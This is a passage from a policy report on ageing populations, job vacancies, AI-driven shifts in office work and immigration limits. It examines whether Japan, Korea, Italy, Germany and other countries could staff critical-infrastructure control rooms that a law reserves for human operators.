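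Migration could change Korea's numbers sooner. According to Financial News (2026), the number of Korean nationals fell by 50,000 in 2025 while the number of foreign residents grew by 70,000. The total population rose slightly, but the share aged 15 to 64 fell from 70.0 to 69.2 per cent in one year.

### Pensioners and operators

A country's old-age ratio can rise without its workforce shrinking. If a country has 100 people of working age and 40 older people, and the older group grows to 60, the ratio rises from 40 to 60. This could put a lot of strain on pensions, but the country would have as many potential dispatchers as before.

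Istat projects that the number of people aged 65 and over in Italy will grow from about 14.5 million in 2025 to 19.0 million in 2050, while the number aged 15 to 64 will fall from 37.3 million to 30.4 million. Measured with this wider working-age range, the ratio of older to working-age people rises by 23 points. It would rise by 12 points even if the working-age population stayed the same, so about half of the increase comes from growth in the number of older people, which does not in itself make operators scarcer.

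The fall in the number of people aged 20 to 64 measures a country's loss of potential workers more directly than the old-age ratio does. The OECD expects this age group to shrink between 2024 and 2064 by 40 per cent in China, more than 35 per cent in Korea and Italy, and more than 30 per cent in Japan and Spain. The average fall is 23 per cent for the OECD's EU members and about 13 per cent for the whole OECD. China ranks only fifth by old-age ratio in 2054, but it loses a larger share of its working-age population than Japan or Spain.

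This measure is probably more relevant to a mandate than the ratio is, because a fixed number of reserved posts takes up a larger share of a smaller workforce. The share would still be small, as in the earlier example. If employment fell in line with the population aged 20 to 64, posts that took 1 per cent of China's workforce in 2024 would take 1.67 per cent in 2064. If the number of reserved posts varied with the number of customers, the burden might not grow, because a smaller population may also need fewer operators.

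Control rooms need a steady supply of recruits as well as a large enough workforce. A useful measure would therefore be the number of young people starting work for each person about to retire. Birth figures give a rough estimate of this for the EU. Births in its present member countries peaked at 6.8 million in 1964, and people born that year will turn 65 in 2029. There were 4.68 million births in 2008, and people born that year will turn 20 in 2028. Ignoring deaths and migration, about 69 people will turn 20 for every 100 who turn 65.

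Korea's age structure points to an even smaller supply of recruits. In 2024, 10.6 per cent of its people were under 15 and 70.2 per cent were aged 15 to 64 (The Korea Times, 2024). For each year of age, Korea therefore has on average only half as many children as people of working age, while Italy has about 63 per cent as many. Korea's children will turn 20 in the 2030s and early 2040s, so employers that need young trainees may feel the shortage before the total workforce has fallen very far.

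These population measures do not show how many people work. The European Commission cites an estimate that the EU's labour force would shrink by 15.6 per cent between 2025 and 2070 if participation rates stayed as they are. If every member country matched Sweden, where participation is highest, the fall would be 2.8 per cent. Matching Sweden may be too much to expect, but participation can change a lot in a decade. Between 2016 and 2025, the employment rate of people aged 55 to 64 rose by 13.5 percentage points among women and 12.2 points among men.

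Later retirement would directly help control rooms by keeping people who already know the job. If the 100 dispatchers in the earlier example stayed for 35 years instead of 30, their control room would need about 2.9 recruits a year instead of 3.3. Higher employment among women would help only if operators recruited and trained them, and if the shifts suited them.

The same rise in the national ratio could also affect two chokepoints very differently, because some regions are shrinking and ageing faster than others. Istat expects the population of northern Italy to fall only from 27.5 million to 27.2 million by 2050, while that of the south falls from 19.7 million to 16.7 million. The south now has the youngest population of Italy's three large regions but would then have the oldest. A grid company might be able to move a control room north, but a port's operator has to find workers nearby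 or persuade them to move.

### Competition from care work

Older people also need care, much of it provided in person. According to the European Commission, the EU had 3.3 million long-term care workers in 2025, or 3.3 for every 100 people aged 65 and over. At that rate, Italy would need about 146,000 more care workers by 2050 for its additional older residents, which is more than half of the 250,000-person mandate in the earlier example. The real number could be higher, because the need for care rises steeply with age and Istat expects the share of Italians aged 85 and over to grow from 4.1 to more than 7 per cent.

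Care and infrastructure work draw on the same shrinking population, but few people could switch between them without retraining. Care work is also badly paid. In Italy, long-term care workers earn only about 65 per cent of the average hourly wage, so a grid company should usually be able to outbid a care home for a school-leaver. Care homes would then bear more of the shortage, although voters waiting for a carer might still blame the mandate for keeping people in jobs that machines could do.

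Hospitals may be stronger competitors for workers, since they also need people willing to train for years and work at night. The EU already lacks about 1.2 million health workers. If rates of illness stayed the same, ageing would require 30 per cent more doctors and 33 per cent more nurses in 2071 than in 2021.

If the state pays the operators or compensates their employers, long-term care and the mandate also compete for public money. The Commission expects average public spending on long-term care to rise from 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 2.5 per cent in 2070. That increase of 0.8 percentage points is about as large as the extra wage bill in the hypothetical mandate, which is 0.75 per cent of output.

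Families do a lot of the caring without pay. In 2019, 20 per cent of women and 13 per cent of men aged 45 to 64 in the EU provided high-intensity care, and many experienced operators are in that age group. Someone who looks after a parent may find rotating night shifts especially difficult and ask for fewer hours or leave. The Commission expects that people born between 1965 and 1980, who will start turning 85 in 2050, will have fewer than half as many relatives and friends to care for them at that age as people born between 1928 and 1945. Those who need care will have to rely more on paid workers, or on fewer relatives who each do more.

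## Unfilled jobs in power, water, transport and communications

A country's age structure shows roughly how many workers it will have, but not how many its employers will need. The vacancy rate is a more direct sign of scarcity. It is the number of unfilled posts as a percentage of all posts, filled and unfilled:

vacancy rate = 100 × unfilled posts ÷ (filled posts + unfilled posts)

A grid company with 97 dispatchers and three vacancies has a vacancy rate of 3 per cent. Under Eurostat's definition, which the data service AllThatStats reproduces, a post counts as vacant only if the employer is actively looking for someone to fill it and people outside the company can apply. The rate therefore excludes crane-driver jobs that a port needs to fill but has given up advertising, and includes jobs advertised before the current driver retires.

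The vacancy rate also depends on how often people leave. Suppose one employer loses 12 per cent of its staff each year and replaces each person in three months, while another loses 3 per cent and takes a year to replace each one. Both have a vacancy rate of about 3 per cent. Control rooms are probably more like the second employer, because dispatchers stay a long time and need long training. A control room can therefore have a low vacancy rate even when its posts are very hard to fill.

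### Why national figures do not compare directly

EU countries all use Eurostat's definition of a job vacancy. In the first quarter of 2026, the vacancy rate was 2.3 per cent in the euro area and 2.1 per cent in the whole EU, according to BTA's *Bulgaria's Job Vacancy Rate among EU's Lowest in Q1 2026* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus job vacancy rate holds steady in early 2026* (2026) reports that Spain had one of the lowest rates, 0.9 per cent, and that Italy's rate had fallen by 0.4 percentage points in a year. In the previous quarter, Germany had one of the highest rates, as did Cyprus, at 2.8 per cent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus ranks alongside Germany and Austria for high job vacancy rates* (2026). Spain has a lower vacancy rate than Germany for now, even though the OECD expects Spain's old-age ratio to rise by twice as much as Germany's over the next thirty years.

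Japan's best-known figure is the ratio of job openings to applicants at Hello Work, its public employment offices. Hello Work Kumamoto's *求人・求職状況及び賃金情報* (2026) listed 12,902 openings and 11,956 applicants in July 2026, a ratio of 1.08. Adnkronos' *Japan Job Availability Down for 3rd Year in FY 2025* (2026) reports a national average of 1.2 for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, the third yearly fall in a row. The ratio leaves out employers and job seekers who find each other without Hello Work. It would also rise if discouraged applicants stopped looking, even if the number of openings stayed the same.

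South Korea's labour ministry surveys about 72,000 employers twice a year. In the first quarter of 2025, employers tried to fill 1,402,000 posts and failed to fill 108,000, or 7.7 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Companies to Hire 470,000 in Q2 and Q3 This Year* (2025). The ministry also calculates a shortage rate, which compares the number of extra people employers say they need with the size of the workforce. This rate was 2.5 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to Jung's *Jeju Province’s Employment Rate Hits Nationwide High of 71.9%* (2026).

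These two figures describe the same labour market. In October 2025 Korean employers said they were short of 449,000 people, 14.8 per cent fewer than a year earlier (Asia Business Daily's *Job Market Tightens... 64,000 Fewer Planned Hires Through March Next Year* (2025)). If that shortage was about 2.5 per cent of all posts, there were about 18 million posts, and the 108,000 that employers had failed to fill were 0.6 per cent of them. Korea's shortage is 7.7, 2.5 or 0.6 per cent, depending on the definition.

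By another measure, Korea has no general shortage of workers, although it is the country whose old-age ratio is rising fastest. The OECD counts 0.17 vacancies per unemployed person in Korea at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 0.29 in 2023. The 2025 figure means there were almost six unemployed people for each vacancy.

Germany's Federal Employment Agency publishes a yearly list of occupations in which employers struggle to fill posts. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Fachkräfte gewinnen und halten* explains that the agency uses six indicators, including how long posts stay open, and that there is no generally accepted definition of a skills shortage. In Italy's Excelsior survey, firms report the share of their planned hires that they expect to be difficult. A firm with 500 employees that plans two hires and expects difficulty filling one would report 50 per cent, although that post is 0.2 per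 cent of its jobs.

China does not seem to publish a national vacancy rate by industry. In past years, its labour ministry has released a ratio of openings to applicants at city job centres and a list of the 100 occupations with the worst shortages. These could show that welders are scarcer than clerks, but not whether a Chinese grid company has more empty posts than a German one.

### Whether critical sectors are worse off

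Japan also reports a vacancy rate by industry. The figures below are for the end of June and come from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *未充足求人の状況*.

| Industry in Japan | Unfilled posts, 2025 | Rate, 2024 | Rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 1,359,500 | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Electricity, gas, heating and water | 800 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Information and communications | 33,400 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
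| Transport and post | 122,100 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Construction | 91,000 | 5.4% | 3.5% |

Power and water companies were short of only about 800 people nationwide. Communications also had a lower vacancy rate than the average industry, while the rate in transport was clearly higher and rising. If a mandate required 250,000 operators, as in the earlier example, a vacancy rate of 0.3 per cent would leave 750 of those jobs unfilled, and a rate of 4.1 per cent would leave 10,250 unfilled.

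The figure for utilities covers all of a company's employees, from accountants to dispatchers, so it would barely change if control rooms were missing a few specialists. It also leaves out many of the people who repair power lines and water mains, because they work for contractors that count as construction firms. In Japan, a mandate limited to control rooms would draw on a well-staffed industry, but a mandate that also covered repairs might not.

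The contrast is sharper in the ministry's figures by occupation. The vacancy rate for drivers and operators of transport or other machinery rose from 4.3 to 6.7 per cent in a year, the highest of any occupational group. The rate was 0.7 per cent for managers and 1.5 per cent for clerical workers. Unfilled posts for drivers and operators grew from 54,100 to 85,900, of which only 11,100 were part-time.

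The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *労働経済動向調査（令和８(2026)年５月）の概況* (2026) reports a quarterly survey of private workplaces with at least 30 regular employees. Its shortage index is the percentage of workplaces with too few regular staff minus the percentage with too many. In May 2026 the index was 47 for all industries, 55 for transport and 54 for communications, with both sectors down from above 60 in February. The survey does not cover utilities, and since May 2025 it has not included a question on the number of unfilled posts.

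Communications looks about as short of staff as transport on this index, although its vacancy rate a year earlier was less than half of transport's. The index counts a workplace that lacks one person the same as a similar workplace that lacks twenty, so it measures how widespread shortages are rather than the number of empty posts, which matters more for a mandate.

Of the surveyed workplaces that had responded to shortages, 69 per cent recruited experienced workers, 17 per cent increased overtime and 12 per cent invested in labour-saving equipment. In transport, only 7 per cent invested in such equipment. A shortage of people does not automatically lead to automation, as transport employers may find machines too expensive or not yet good enough.

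Transport and warehousing jobs also seem harder than average to fill in Korea. They made up 14 per cent of the posts that employers failed to fill in early 2025 (15,000 of 108,000), but only 8 per cent of the hires that companies planned for the following six months (37,000 of 470,000). The comparison is imperfect because the two figures cover different periods.

Eurostat's vacancy figures by broad industry are highest for administrative and support services, which include temporary employment agencies, in both the euro area and the EU. Energy, water, transport and communications all have lower figures. These broad figures can hide a serious shortage in a single occupation, such as railway signallers, and Eurostat gives figures by occupation only for countries that provide them voluntarily.

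### Energy workers in Germany

Germany has more detailed data on individual occupations. The German Economic Institute (IW) estimates the shortage of skilled workers in each of 1,300 occupations. IW combines the employment agency's records with a survey of employers, since the agency does not know of every open post (*Berechnung von Fachkräfteengpässen nach Wirtschaftszweigen*, 2025). It then subtracts the number of suitably qualified unemployed people from the number of open posts in each occupation.

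Suppose employers in a country want ten electricians and five clerks, while six electricians and twenty clerks are out of work. The country has 26 unemployed people for 15 posts, but it is still short of four electricians. Another thousand unemployed clerks would not reduce that shortage unless some retrained as electricians.

*Berufswechsel für den Ausbau erneuerbarer Energien* (Malin, Arndt and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for 31 shortage occupations that Germany needs to expand wind, solar and hydrogen power. Vacancies in these occupations rose from 115,345 in 2014 to 184,548 in 2024. For nearly 120,000 of the 2024 vacancies, or about 65 per cent, no unemployed person in Germany was looking for such a job.

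Some of the 120,000 posts may have been filled, because an employer can train someone from a different occupation or hire someone who already has a job, although another employer may then need a replacement. But the method can also understate the shortage, because an unemployed electrician in Munich offsets an open post in Hamburg even if the electrician will never move there.

Many of these people would build new energy systems rather than operate existing ones, so a law requiring humans in grid control rooms would not cover most of the unfilled jobs. The shortage would matter more if the law reserved repair work for people. The shortage of signallers that stopped trains in Berlin in 2025 had a narrower cause, since each signal box there requires its own qualification. Nobody could have predicted it from the unemployment rate or a national count of railway workers.

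A weak economy is slowing the growth of Germany's overall shortage of skilled workers. KOFA, the institute's centre for advising companies on skilled workers, reports in its *Fachkräftereport März 2026* (2026) that shortages grew by 6.6 per cent between January and March, compared with 8.8 per cent in the same months of 2025. Hiring usually picks up in spring, so the smaller rise is a sign of weaker demand. Vacancy figures from 2026 therefore partly reflect the business cycle and are a poor guide to the 2040s.

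### Projections to 2040

The Recruit Works Institute's *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan* shows how forecasters arrive at a much larger number. The institute, which belongs to the recruitment company Recruit, first estimates how many workers employers in each industry will want, based on the industry's production, wages and working hours. It then estimates the share of men and women of each age who will work and multiplies these shares by an official population projection. Finally, it adjusts wages and unemployment according to the balance of openings and applicants, and feeds the results back into both estimates.

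In this simulation, the number of workers falls from 65.9 million in 2022 to 57.7 million in 2040. Employers would want 68.7 million, because older people still need deliveries, shops and medical care after they stop working. That leaves a shortage of 11 million workers, or 16 per cent of demand.

| Occupations in Japan | Shortage in 2030 | Shortage in 2040 | Share of 2040 demand |
|---|---|---|---|
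| Drivers, couriers, warehouse staff and train operators | 379,000 | 998,000 | 24.2% |
| Construction workers and electricians | 223,000 | 657,000 | 22.0% |
| Factory and machine maintenance workers | 221,000 | 1,124,000 | 13.3% |
| Clerks, technicians, teachers and other specialists | Surplus of 213,000 | 1,566,000 | 6.8% |

The forecast has no group for grid dispatchers, but they would probably count as technicians, who are in the group with the smallest percentage shortage. Ports and railways depend more on the groups in the first two rows. Transport is thus a bigger problem than power in both the forecast and the present vacancy rates.

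The shortage of 11 million depends heavily on how many people choose to work. The Japanese government institute mentioned earlier had a scenario with 67.3 million workers in 2040, which would leave a shortage of only 1.4 million against Recruit Works' estimate of demand. That figure is too optimistic, because the scenario assumes economic growth, which would also increase the demand for workers.

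Recruit Works' assumptions about technology matter more for a mandate. It fitted its equations to data from before 2019 and assumed that each industry would need the same mix of occupations in 2040 as in 2020. If AI let an insurance company handle the same number of claims with half as many clerks, the forecast would not reflect that. The institute presents the 11 million as the result of doing nothing, and the first remedy it recommends is rapid automation.

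Companies are already using the number to make that case. News On Japan's *Hitachi Turns to AI to Ease Labor Shortages* reports that Hitachi's president cited the forecast at an exhibition in September 2026, where the company showed robots for factories and infrastructure. One exhibit was a virtual copy of a nuclear power plant that lets people check conditions without visiting. Hitachi eventually wants to combine this with robots that inspect the plant when something is wrong.

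Japan's economy ministry projects a surplus of office workers in 2040, alongside shortages of people who do physical work on site and people who can put AI and robots to use. Recruit Works also forecasts a shortage of manual workers, but its forecast for clerks differs, largely because the ministry allows for much more technological change.

Other countries' projections are harder to compare with these. *Mittelfristprognose* (Zika, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), written for Germany's labour ministry, forecasts the country's labour market only to 2029. Italy's Excelsior programme covers about the next five years and Korea's official forecasts about the next ten, so neither reaches the 2040s.

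German projections by Maier, Zika and Wolter are more useful for their method than for their dates. They sort occupations by whether jobs are being gained or lost and whether enough young people are entering. Occupations gaining jobs include the technical operation of railways, aviation and shipping, while those losing jobs include energy technology. An occupation that loses jobs can still run short of people. If it needs 5 per cent fewer workers but 20 per cent retire, it must replace three-quarters of those who retire.

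### Whether AI could end the shortage

All of this assumes that today's office workers will still have office jobs. If AI takes over much of that work, millions of people may need new jobs, and some could learn to run a control room or drive a crane. A country might then have plenty of potential operators in the 2040s despite an older population.

The numbers make this plausible. Japan's vacancy figures imply that it has roughly 10 million clerical employees, and fewer than one in a hundred of them could fill all 85,900 vacancies for drivers and machine operators. To end the whole shortage that Recruit Works projects, AI would have to remove about 48 per cent of the expected demand for clerks, technicians and other specialists. Removing 14 per cent would release enough people to cover that group's own shortage and those in transport and construction.

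Korea offers the most suggestive recent evidence. In July 2026 the number of employed people aged 15 to 29 was 191,000 lower than a year earlier, the 45th monthly fall in a row. Financial News' *Employment Rose by More Than 100,000* (2026) attributes this partly to companies hiring fewer new staff as AI and robots take over work. SBS Star's *Number of Employed Falls for First Time Since Martial Law* reports that professional, scientific and technical services lost 89,000 workers in May while transport and warehousing gained 36,000. Both changes are what one would expect if AI were pushing people out of office work and into transport.

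These figures do not prove that AI is moving workers from professional services into transport. Korea's government has not yet decided whether AI has directly affected professional jobs. Financial News also blames young people's preference for large companies, and Korea has fewer young people each year, so their employment would tend to fall anyway. Nobody has shown that the people who left professional services are the ones who joined transport firms.

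By contrast, European figures, though imperfect, show little sign of a glut of clerks. Clerical support workers had a vacancy rate of 7.3 per cent in Eurostat's experimental figures by occupation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU struggles to fill top management roles as vacancy rates hit 8.4%*. That is almost five times Japan's rate for clerks. Eurostat bases these figures partly on online job advertisements, which overrepresent some occupations, and companies may advertise office jobs online more often than jobs for crane drivers.

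To become operators, people who lose office work would first need the right skills. In Germany, 61.1 per cent of the open posts without a matching unemployed person in 2025 required vocational training rather than a more advanced qualification (KOFA's *Jahresrückblick 2025* (2026)). A former insurance clerk would need a new apprenticeship to fill one of these posts. Control-room work may suit former office workers better than cable repair, since dispatchers also spend their day at screens, making decisions and talking to colleagues.

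However, employers may not want beginners. Korean companies most often blamed unfilled posts on a lack of applicants with the right experience (25.6 per cent of cases). In August 2026 employers were offering more jobs but still preferred experienced workers, according to NewsTomato's *제조업 고용 15개월 만에 '증가'…청년 고용은 48개월째 '한파'* (2026). A state that wanted to keep human operators could pay to train them, but it would have to start several years before it needed them. AI could shorten the training by telling new operators what to do, but relying on its advice would defeat part of the law's purpose.

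Distance is another obstacle. Recruit Works expects Tokyo to have 640,000 more workers than it needs in 2040, while Niigata will lack 34 per cent of the workers it needs and Kyoto 39 per cent. An office worker who loses a job in Tokyo might commute to neighbouring Kanagawa, which would be short of 695,000 people, but not to a port in Niigata. As in Italy, operators could move control rooms to where the workers are, but not ports. These regional forecasts are rough, because the institute capped some trends to avoid implausible results.

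Someone who starts a three-year dispatcher course at 25 can work for 37 years before turning 65, while someone who starts at 55 can work for only seven. To maintain a staff of 100 dispatchers, a control room would need to train about 14 people a year if they all started at 55, but only about three if they started at 25. Korea's young job seekers would therefore be far more useful than the same number of clerks near retirement.

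Employers can also gain time by keeping the operators they have. In a survey by Germany's chambers of commerce, 63 per cent of companies thought tax advantages for employees of pension age would help keep older people at work (DIHK).

Pay is the remaining objection, and AI may weaken it. Korean companies attributed 20.6 per cent of their unfilled posts to wages and other working conditions below applicants' expectations. A programmer used to a high salary may refuse to work nights at a port. But if AI also reduced what programmers could earn elsewhere, the port job would become more attractive by comparison. A mandate might add to its appeal by protecting the job from automation.

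A surplus of office workers would thus probably help fill jobs in control rooms more than in ports or repair crews, and younger workers would probably help more than older ones. But the surplus would not necessarily make a mandate cheaper. In the earlier example of 250,000 operators, the extra wage bill was €15 billion a year. Suppose AI displaced so many people that operators' pay fell by 20 per cent, from €80,000 to €64,000, but also made the machines free. The extra wage bill would rise to €16 billion, even though there was no labour shortage.

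## Openness to foreign workers

A state that runs short of workers can also admit some from abroad. Openness to immigration means how many foreign workers a state admits and lets stay, relative to its size, and in which jobs. People who call a country open may have any of four things in mind:

1. the share of its workers who come from abroad, which reflects decades of past policy
2. how many people it admits each year for every 1,000 residents
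3. what its law allows, such as a yearly quota or a list of permitted jobs
4. whether its public wants more foreign workers.

The first three are easier to compare across countries than the fourth.

| Country | Foreign share of residents | Latest change in permanent immigration | Main legal limit on foreign workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 4% | Down more than 10% (2024) | Yearly quota of work permits |
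| Japan | 3% | Up more than 5% (2024) | Ceilings on two programmes |
| China | Under 0.1% | No comparable figure | Permits mostly for skilled workers |
| Germany | 19.1% | Down 12% (2024) | Qualifications, but no overall cap |
| Italy | 11.2% | Up (2025), after a 16% fall (2024) | Quotas for workers from outside the EU |
| Spain | 18.4% | Up 25% (2025) | Permits tied to a job offer |
| United States | About 15% | Down 14% (2025) | Yearly caps on most work visas |

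The shares for Germany, Italy and Spain come from the Spanish Institute for Migration Analysis, which uses OECD data. They count everyone born abroad, including people who have since become citizens. The East Asian figures count only foreign nationals, and would be slightly higher under the European definition.

Immigrants tend to be young, so their share of the workforce is usually higher than their share of the population. They make up about 19 per cent of the workforce in the United States, but so far only about 4 per cent in Japan and Korea, the two countries where the ratio of older to working-age people will be highest in 2054.

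Japan has a fifth of the American share of foreign residents, but it seems to be adding to that share at a similar speed. Its foreign population grew by 353,696 in a year, or 2.9 for every 1,000 residents. The United States admitted about 1.23 million permanent immigrants in 2025, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, or 3.6 per 1,000. Korea's foreign population grew by 70,000 in a year, or 1.4 per 1,000, and Italy's net immigration in 2025 was 5 per 1,000, based on Istat's figure. These figures are not quite comparable, because Japan's includes people who will have to leave again and Italy's subtracts those who left.

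### Quotas and arrivals

Allowing more foreign workers in does not always mean that more people come. Italy sets quotas for workers from outside the EU several years ahead, and it raised them from 136,000 for 2023 to 151,000 for 2024, but permanent migration to Italy fell by 16 per cent in 2024 (OECD 2025). The two figures can move in opposite directions because permanent migration also includes families, refugees and EU citizens, while the quota includes seasonal workers who go home. Many quota places also never lead to a residence permit. For 2026 to 2028 the government has allowed 497,550 entries, about 10 per cent more than in the previous three years.

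Permanent migration to Italy rose again in 2025, according to SOL's *OCDE* (2026), an article on the OECD's *International Migration Outlook 2026* (2026). La Nación's *Migración a países desarrollados bajó por segundo año consecutivo* reports that migration to Spain rose by 25 per cent. It had fallen by 2 per cent the year before.

Korea's employment permit system lets employers that cannot find Korean workers, such as factories and farms, hire from partner countries. The government raised the yearly quota to a record 165,000 in 2024, then cut it to 130,000 for 2025 and 80,000 for 2026. Permanent migration to Korea, which by the OECD's definition excludes most permit workers, fell by more than 10 per cent in 2024 (OECD 2025).

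Korea may have cut its quota because it needed fewer foreign workers, rather than because it had become less willing to admit them. Employers had left many of the 2024 places unused, and Korea has no general shortage of workers. The reason matters for a human-operation mandate because a government that cut its quota for lack of demand could raise it again when a shortage came.

Germany has no overall cap on skilled workers. Its Skilled Immigration Act took effect in 2020, and a reform in 2023 and 2024 made it easier for people with vocational training and work experience to immigrate. In many occupations, they no longer need a German authority to recognise their qualification before they come. Since June 2024, an "opportunity card" has also let some of them enter the country to look for a job. Most of the German posts without a matching unemployed person require vocational training, so the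 reform addresses the right shortage. Permanent migration still fell by 12 per cent in 2024. That total includes refugees and families, so it does not show that the reform failed, but the reform evidently did not make up for the other falls. The government that took office in 2025 wants fewer asylum seekers and plans an agency to bring in skilled workers faster, so the two kinds of migration may continue to diverge.

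China's 2020 census counted about 846,000 foreign nationals on the mainland, or 0.06 per cent of the population. The country's permit system favours highly paid and highly educated people. The latest change, a visa introduced in October 2025 for young science and technology graduates, does not help ports recruit foreign crane drivers.

Even if China wanted many more immigrants, its size would make it hard to find enough. To match the foreign share of Japan's population, it would need about 46 million foreign residents, whereas all OECD countries together admitted 6.1 million permanent immigrants in 2025. Whatever its law allows, China would therefore have to find most of its future operators among its own citizens.

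### Japan's ceilings

Japan admits workers for hands-on jobs mainly through two programmes. The Specified Skilled Worker programme began in 2019 and covers 16 sectors, including food service. The other is an intern scheme that critics accuse of supplying cheap labour and violating human rights. A training and employment programme will replace it from April 2027.

Jiji Press' *Japan to Cap Foreign Workers at 1.23 M. through FY 2028* reports that officials proposed in December 2025 to cap the two programmes at 1,231,900 people through March 2029. Up to 805,700 of them could hold Type 1 status, the basic level of the skilled worker programme. This is slightly below the government's earlier plan to accept up to 820,000 people at that level, as reported by the Inquirer. It would still be more than double the ceiling for the programme's first five years.

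The ceilings limit how many people may be in Japan at once, not how many may arrive each year. Japan's Ministry of Justice treats them as firm unless the economy changes greatly, and it stopped most new approvals for restaurant workers in April 2026 when that sector neared its limit. Across all sectors, however, Jiji Press' *Japan Specified Skilled Workers Hit Record 390,296* (2026) shows that about 382,000 people held Type 1 status at the end of 2025, less than half the number allowed.

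Most of Japan's 2.57 million foreign employees are outside both programmes. The largest group on work visas is engineers, interpreters and other professionals, who numbered more than 458,000 in June 2025, according to The Tokyo Foundation. Japan does not currently cap their number.

Japan's openness to foreign workers may soon change. *Japans Regierung prüft eine Obergrenze für die Einwanderung von Ausländern* (Ziegler 2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government plans to decide by the end of March 2027 how many foreigners may live and work in the country. A working group began studying the question on 7 August 2026. The options include a limit on the foreign share of the population and new ceilings on some types of visa, according to Tokyo Weekender.

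The idea came from the Japan Innovation Party, the junior partner in the governing coalition, which had asked for an overall cap. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Japan* explains that the coalition agreement softened this to "quantitative management" to avoid a quarrel within Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party. Some of the party's members listen to businesses and rural areas that lack workers. Ziegler's *Fast zwei Drittel der Unternehmen in Japan fürchten Folgen ohne weitere Zuwanderung* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of companies that already employ foreigners expect trouble running their business if the government limits immigration.

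Staying in Japan has also become harder. Since 1 October 2026, applicants for permanent residence have had to show a household income above the Japanese average and pension prospects equal to 30 years of contributions. The fee has risen from ¥10,000 to ¥200,000. Renewing an ordinary residence permit will cost ¥75,000 instead of ¥6,000, according to the magazine of Tokyo's foreign correspondents' club (FCCJ, 2026). A Nepali factory worker interviewed in DW's *Japan needs more foreign workers, but many feel unwelcome* (2026) earns ¥145,000 a month, so one renewal would take about half a month's pay.

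### How many workers Japan would give up

Japan's aid agency, the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), estimated in 2024 that the country would have 5.91 million foreign workers in 2040, almost a million fewer than it would need to meet the government's economic growth target. The labour ministry's projection is lower, at 4.1 to 4.5 million.

Japan's foreign workforce would have to grow by about 220,000 a year to rise from 2.57 million to 5.91 million in fifteen years, and it is roughly on that path. The number of foreign workers is equal to about 64 per cent of the number of foreign residents. At that ratio, the 353,696 foreign residents added in the latest year would include about 226,000 workers. To meet the whole need that JICA estimates, Japan would have to add foreign workers more than a quarter faster.

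A limit on the foreign share of the population could keep Japan from reaching the 5.91 million foreign workers JICA expects in 2040. At the same rate of employment, that many workers would mean about 9.3 million foreign residents, or 8 per cent of the 113 million people Japan expects to have that year. In an official projection from 2023, the share does not reach 10 per cent until 2070. If the government set a limit of, for example, 5 per cent, Japan could have about 5.65 million foreign residents in 2040 and 3.6 million foreign workers. That would be 2.3 million fewer workers than JICA's figure and also below the labour ministry's range.

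However, JICA's estimate of how many foreign workers Japan needs depends on the growth target. Japan would need fewer if it accepted slower growth or automated faster.

### Using AI instead of immigrants

In early November 2026, Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister responsible for policy on foreign residents, called for a lower long-term ceiling on foreign workers because AI would soon be able to take over many tasks, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japans Ministerin für Ausländerpolitik fordert niedrigere Obergrenze für die Aufnahme ausländischer Arbeitskräfte*. Onoda is also the minister for AI strategy, according to *ONODA Kimi*, her official profile from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

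Japan calculates its ceilings on foreign workers in a way that would let officials lower them by assuming that AI will save labor. For each sector, officials estimate how many workers it will lack, then subtract what they expect it to gain from higher productivity and from hiring more people at home. The remainder is the number of foreigners the sector may employ. If officials expected a sector to lack 100,000 workers, save 30,000 through productivity and find 20,000 more in Japan, its ceiling would be 50,000. If they assumed that AI would save another 20,000 workers, the ceiling would drop to 30,000, even if the sector had not yet adopted the technology.

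A September 2026 Ministry of Justice document records requests from the government's expert advisers to check the assumed gains against actual results and to avoid unrealistic targets. Officials plan to review the results before setting the next five-year ceilings, which start in April 2029.

Onoda's argument applies less well to the capped programmes than to the uncapped visa. Construction, nursing and food service need people who can work with their hands, while the engineers and office specialists on the professional visa hold the jobs most exposed to AI. AI could still reduce the need for foreign builders and carers if Japanese office workers who lost their jobs moved into this work.

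The proposal matters for a human-operation mandate mostly if the forecast is wrong. A government that lowered the ceiling on foreign workers in 2029 and then found that capable robots were still ten years away would have neither the workers nor the machines. Employers would compete harder for the remaining Japanese workers, which would raise operators' pay. If the forecast is right, employers would compete less for workers, but a government that had relied on machines everywhere else might see less reason to exclude them from control rooms.

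The government has not chosen machines over immigrants in every sector. It has proposed adding aviation to the programme that starts in April 2027, according to Japan Today's *Japan plans to add aviation sector to new foreign worker program*, and the plans from December 2025 added distribution and warehousing. These sectors support the movement of goods and people, and Japan's vacancy rates are highest in transport. Even a government that wants fewer foreigners overall may therefore admit more of them to jobs close to critical infrastructure.

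### What the Japanese public wants

Surveys of Japanese opinion on foreign workers conflict, largely because their questions differ. In May 2026, 58.2 per cent of respondents supported accepting more foreign workers and 33.2 per cent opposed it, according to Jiji Press' *FOCUS* (2026). But in a poll by the Yomiuri newspaper and Waseda University, 59 per cent opposed "actively" accepting foreigners as a labour force, according to Asia News Network's *Survey finds 59% of Japanese opposed to actively accepting foreign workers* (2025). When the University of Tokyo asked about foreigners settling in Japan, 56.3 per cent opposed accepting more, Tokyo Weekender reports.

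These polls differ on whether Japan is open or closed to foreign workers, but they are more consistent on the direction of change. Support in the Jiji poll fell by 4.1 percentage points in a year, opposition in the Yomiuri poll rose from 46 to 59 per cent, and opposition to settlement rose by 20.7 points in about two years. *Japanese Public Sets High Bar for Immigrants*, a survey by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute taken around the general election of February 2026, found that opinion depends heavily on conditions.

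The question about settlement is probably the most useful for assessing a mandate, because control rooms need people who stay for decades. Voters who welcome foreigners to wait tables for five years may not want them to spend their careers running the grid.

International surveys such as the World Values Survey use the same questions in many countries, which avoids the problem of wording. But the surveys run only every few years, and Japanese opinion has changed a lot in less time than that.

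### Whether immigrants could fill the reserved posts

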